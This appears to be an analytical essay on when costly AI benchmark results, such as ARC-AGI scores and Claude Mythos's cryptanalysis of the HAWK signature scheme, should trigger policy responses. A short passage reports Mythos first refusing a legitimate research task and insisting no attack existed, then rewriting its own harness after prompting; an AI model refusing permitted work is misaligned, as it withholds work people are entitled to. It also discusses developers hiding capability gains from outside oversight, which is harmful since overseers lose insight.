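Chollet also has a deeper reason to care about cost. Since 2019 he has defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a system that needs vast resources to learn something is less intelligent than one that needs few. This can separate systems that accuracy alone does not: Vahdati and colleagues found ARC systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists data, time, compute and risk among the resources a system can use up, but its score counts only actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

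(h / a)²

with a cap for models that do much better than people. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%.

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra overtook people in September 2026, when it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. But its run on the 55 semi-private games cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

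Planners can accept Chollet's definition and still take expensive results seriously. His 2024 post made cost a required part of ARC Prize's reports, but it also told readers to plan for these abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition may be so tight that ARC-AGI measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also points out that a system can outdo an educated adult on tasks that require a lot of knowledge and still score near zero on ARC's puzzles. For safety, inefficiency often doesn't matter, because an attacker who breaks into a bank does harm even if the attack takes a billion tokens.

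The second premise, that prices fall, is usually right, and the first price is often higher than it needed to be. Chollet and colleagues describe one puzzle on which Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens and the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro needed 96. Special engineering also spreads. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles this year, and the best scored 91.25%. The 2025 winner scored 24.03%, and Poetiq's scaffold had reached only 54% on a similar set in late 2025. All the winning programs are open source and run offline.

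Some buyers, such as intelligence services, can already easily afford a full benchmark run, even at $1,000 per task. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord compared the early years of chatbots to Coca-Cola, which is the same drink whether a president or a beggar buys it. He thinks that period ended when OpenAI introduced a tier at ten times the price. But a wealthy organization can also hire people. If a specialist would do the task for $800, an AI that does it for $1,000 adds little, unless specialists are scarce, slow or unwilling to do that kind of work.

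Some defenses take much longer than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the effort to standardize cryptography that can withstand quantum computers as nearly a decade long, whereas a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers within a day. The fourth premise therefore justifies starting the slow work early, but not doing everything at once.

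### The case for waiting

A high price keeps most people from using an AI capability for a while. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, suggests that the first AI systems to match people at a job may cost more than the people do. Policymakers could then watch demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before those systems change society. This is a good reason to delay the most expensive measures, but some action is still warranted because nobody knows how long the protection will last.

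The engineering behind the result may also fail on other tasks. A planner can check by running the unchanged scaffold on new tasks. This usually takes much less time than waiting for a lower price, so doubt about transfer is a reason to pay for a test rather than wait. If the scaffold fails, that finding applies only to the current model, because the next one may not need the scaffold.

Real work may also lack the checks that a benchmark provides. Chollet and colleagues argue that current models can reliably automate a type of task only if the training data covers it well and something can verify the answers. They add that building verifiers is expensive, specialized work. Their argument gives strong reason to doubt that a mathematics score predicts the automation of management consulting, but much less reason to dismiss the risk of automated hacking, because an attacker can tell whether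 a break-in worked.

False alarms are the most serious worry, because they cost money and make the next warning easier to dismiss. When Anthropic let a few organizations test its Claude Mythos model, the BBC reported that finance ministers and central bankers feared for the security of financial systems. Industry of Anonymity, a newsletter, treats this reaction as part of a familiar argument between people who expect AI to transform hacking and skeptics who consider the claims hype. A government that spends heavily every time such a story appears will soon lose the skeptics' cooperation.

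How confident a planner needs to be that a danger is real depends on the size of the response. Suppose a full response costs $200 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. It is worth the money only if the chance of real danger is above 20%. Preparation that costs $5 million and would prevent $250 million of damage by making the later response faster is worth the money if the chance is above 2%. A result that puts the chance between 2% and 20% therefore justifies preparation but not the full response.

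### HAWK, where one success was enough

Anthropic's attack on HAWK, published in July 2026, shows that a high price can give little protection. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for new standards.

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest keys, HAWK-256, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

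Anthropic estimates that the discovery took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. That is far more per task than anything else in this comparison of benchmarks and agents, and no company would pay it to fix an ordinary bug. But many criminal groups and every major intelligence service would consider it cheap for an attack on a signature scheme that banks or governments relied on.

The $100,000 is also a one-time cost. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's released program recovers a HAWK-256 key in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. That is about 355 core-hours, or roughly $18 if a core costs 5 cents an hour. An attacker who paid for the discovery and then recovered 1,000 keys would spend about $118 per key, while one who used the published method would spend only about $18.

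Nobody lost any money, because no product used HAWK. The larger keys also remain impractical to attack, although they are much weaker than HAWK's designers believed. Anthropic had told the designers in June, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication. If millions of devices had already used HAWK, replacing it could have taken years.

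The special engineering would not have kept many people out either. The researcher who worked with Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave general advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The harness resembled Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding product, with several agents working together. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. Access was the greater obstacle for outsiders, because Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

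Anthropic published a second attack alongside this one, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It also cost about $100,000, and it was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. But cheaper tokens would not make it dangerous, because it works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and the attacker must get the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog, calls the two results "very different in quality", but a planner who looked only at their cost would have treated them alike.

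The two attacks also differed in how easy they were to check. Anthropic's researchers could run the HAWK attack from start to finish and see whether it recovered the key. Mythos found its improved AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Criminals face the same difficulty. If a model gives them a hundred plausible attack plans and one works, they have to identify it. Testing a stolen key takes seconds, but testing a weapon may require physical trials, which can cost far more than the tokens.

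Ord draws the same distinction when he discusses stolen models. He expects inference scaling to make stolen model weights "somewhat" less valuable, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. (The abstract of an earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), omits "somewhat".) But he makes an exception for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person could use 100,000 times the usual compute on those tasks, which nobody could afford for everyday use. More models would then be good enough, including some that regulators don't watch.

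In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. The smaller model falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for extra duties, and the larger one is far above it. Ord would keep such thresholds but have regulators also test models with large inference budgets. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* builds on Ord's work and proposes three reforms to rules that focus on training. Current methods level off, as Ord acknowledges, so a small model can't reach every result by using more inference compute.

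### Harms that depend on volume

AI's effects on jobs depend on whether companies can use it for thousands or millions of tasks, rather than on a single result such as one AI-written legal contract. At that scale, the cost per task determines how far the effects spread. A system that does one million tasks a year costs $1 billion at $1,000 per task and $10 million at $10 per task.

A planner can calculate the price at which replacement starts to pay. Let H be what a person charges, p the share of tasks the system solves, and k the cost of checking each of its answers. If a person redoes the failures, trying the system first saves money when the cost of an attempt is below

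p × H − k

If a person charges $100 per task, and a system solves 60% of the tasks and its work costs $10 per task to check, the system breaks even at $50 per task. A result that cost $1,000 per task is far above that, however impressive the score.

The same reasoning applies to running many AI systems as researchers, which worries people who think AI could speed up its own development. Suppose a laboratory has $100 million a year to spend on them. If it costs $1 million to get as much research from AI as one person does in a year, the laboratory can add the equivalent of 100 people. At $10,000, it can add the equivalent of 10,000, which may increase its research staff many times over, although the AI researchers would still compete for computers to run their experiments.

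Ord makes this point with chips instead of money. A developer that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. If the model reaches its level of skill only by using 100 times as much inference compute, the developer can apply it to only 1% as many tasks. That would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems, but the size of the reduction depends on how many copies the developer could otherwise run. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer could run millions of copies, and 1% of one million is 10,000.

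Volume depends on diffusion as well as price. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan divides this kind of transformation into invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals make simple apps with the editor. He stresses the large gap between models and products, and says that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products are useful. On this view, a record score comes at the very start of a long process. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades, according to Velikov's summary of the paper.

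Some evidence suggests that businesses will be slow to adopt AI even after its price drops. *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) reports that companies with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI, but not more likely to adopt robots or specialized software. A company that needs to reorganize before it can use AI won't start using it as soon as the price drops. Chollet and colleagues, who are impressed by recent models, still estimated in January 2026 that existing technology would take another 5 to 10 years to spread, even within business.

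*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption also applies much better to some users than to others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and buy insurance, but a criminal doesn't, and an AI laboratory can use its own model for research before anyone outside has seen it. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual effects on most jobs, but we can infer little from it about HAWK-like attacks or automated AI research.

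Velikov writes that Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to favor resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, over attempts to keep AI in few hands, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Better software patching and backup systems would be useful whether or not a particular benchmark result leads to real-world harm, so such measures make sense while the result is still expensive.

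### A trigger with two levels

A planner can use these distinctions to write a rule with two levels:

- **Prepare** when a credible result appears in a listed area of concern, at any price.
- **Act** when the cost per solved task falls below a stated figure, or immediately if one success would be enough to cause serious harm.

Preparing means repeating the result, testing whether it transfers, estimating how fast the price will fall, deciding who will give the order to act, and starting whatever part of the response takes longest. Acting means taking measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as restricting a model, replacing a vulnerable system or changing the law.

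The stated figure has to be higher than the price at which the harm begins. Suppose a result costs $1,000 per task today, would do widespread harm at $10, and calls for a response that takes 18 months. If the price falls tenfold a year, it reaches $10 in 24 months, and a response that starts today is finished 6 months before then. If the price falls 50-fold a year, it reaches $10 in about 14 months, and the same response is finished about 4 months too late. In both cases, an organization that waited until the price reached $10 would be unprotected for the next 18 months.

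If the price falls by a factor of r each year and the response takes L years, the response has to start when the price is

start price = harmful price × rᴸ

Preparation helps by reducing L. These are the results if it cuts the response from 18 months to 6:

| Yearly fall in price | Start price, 18-month response | Start price, 6-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $316 | $32 |
| 50-fold | $3,536 | $71 |

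With the faster fall in cost, an unprepared organization should have acted when the task still cost about $3,500. A prepared one could wait another 8 months before acting, by which time it would know much more about whether the danger was real. But preparation only helps if it can be finished within those 8 months.

The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell too quickly for an 18-month response to keep up. A response started when o3 was announced in December 2024 would have finished at least 4 months after Claude Opus 4.6 beat the o3 preview's best score for less than it costs to pay a person. These puzzles didn't require a response, but the same could happen with a task that does.

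### Allowing for special engineering

A result that depends on a scaffold built for one benchmark should still count at the first level, unless the scaffold contains the answers. The transfer test is then the first preparation, because it is cheap and may make the others unnecessary. Ordinary product settings, such as the two OpenAI used to triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, shouldn't count as special engineering.

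At the second level, how to treat a result depends on the harm. If the harm occurs only at high volume, the price per task should include the engineers' time. When a scaffold transfers to new types of task, that time is spread over so many tasks that it adds almost nothing to the price of each, so the engineering cost offers little protection. If every new type of task needs its own engineering, the price may stay above the stated figure for years, and it is reasonable to wait.

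If one success is enough, special engineering is a reason to wait only if the people who might misuse the model couldn't do the engineering themselves, copy it, or hire someone to do it. The AES attack suggests that this engineering can take fairly little work. Mythos at first declined to look for an attack and insisted that none was possible. After a researcher sent one message saying that models need "a good amount of prompting", it rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas. It then worked for three days with only three more substantive messages, all telling it to aim higher. The researcher supplied an initial scaffold and persistence, but no cryptographic insight.

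### How could the rule fail?

The rule depends on somebody paying for an expensive test and publishing the result. Nobody knew about the weakness in HAWK until Anthropic spent $100,000 looking. Public rankings can also leave out expensive runs. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Taken literally, this limit would exclude all twelve of Astra's runs, which ARC Prize described in a separate post. A government that wants early warnings may have to pay for tests at budgets that no customer would choose.

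Developers can also reduce the inference compute a result requires before outsiders see it. Ord describes a process in which a developer gives a model a lot of inference compute, trains a new model to produce the same answers without it, and repeats. DeepMind used this method to train AlphaGo Zero, its Go program. The network searched through possible moves during practice games, and the developers then trained it to choose well without searching. After 40 days of training, the full program had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. With the search switched off, it reached 3,055, the level of a professional.

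Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models as for Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner. If it does, a laboratory could develop an expensive ability and then make it cheap without announcing either step, and the planner would see the first and second levels crossed on the same day. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

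A wrong price could trigger the rule or prevent it from triggering. If the limit were $4,000 per puzzle, an organization would have acted on ARC Prize's first estimate for the o3 preview, about $3,000, then stopped when the estimate rose tenfold. The rule should therefore use the prices customers pay or, if there are none, a range of estimates.

Planners may also put a harm in the wrong category. Automated AI research seems to depend on volume, but a single discovery, such as a much cheaper way to train models, could benefit every later model. The laboratory would pay for the discovery once, as Anthropic did with HAWK. When it isn't clear whether one success would be enough to cause harm, it is safer to assume that it would. But a planner who assumes this about every harm will act on every expensive result and cause the false alarms that the rule should prevent.

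Developers announce new records almost every week, so the first level's "at any price" would keep an organization permanently preparing unless it listed its areas of concern beforehand. Preparation can also become a substitute for action. An official who has commissioned a study can tell critics that the matter is being dealt with, then commission another when the price falls. Writing down the price, the deadline and the name of the person who must decide makes this harder, though the rule cannot force that person to act.
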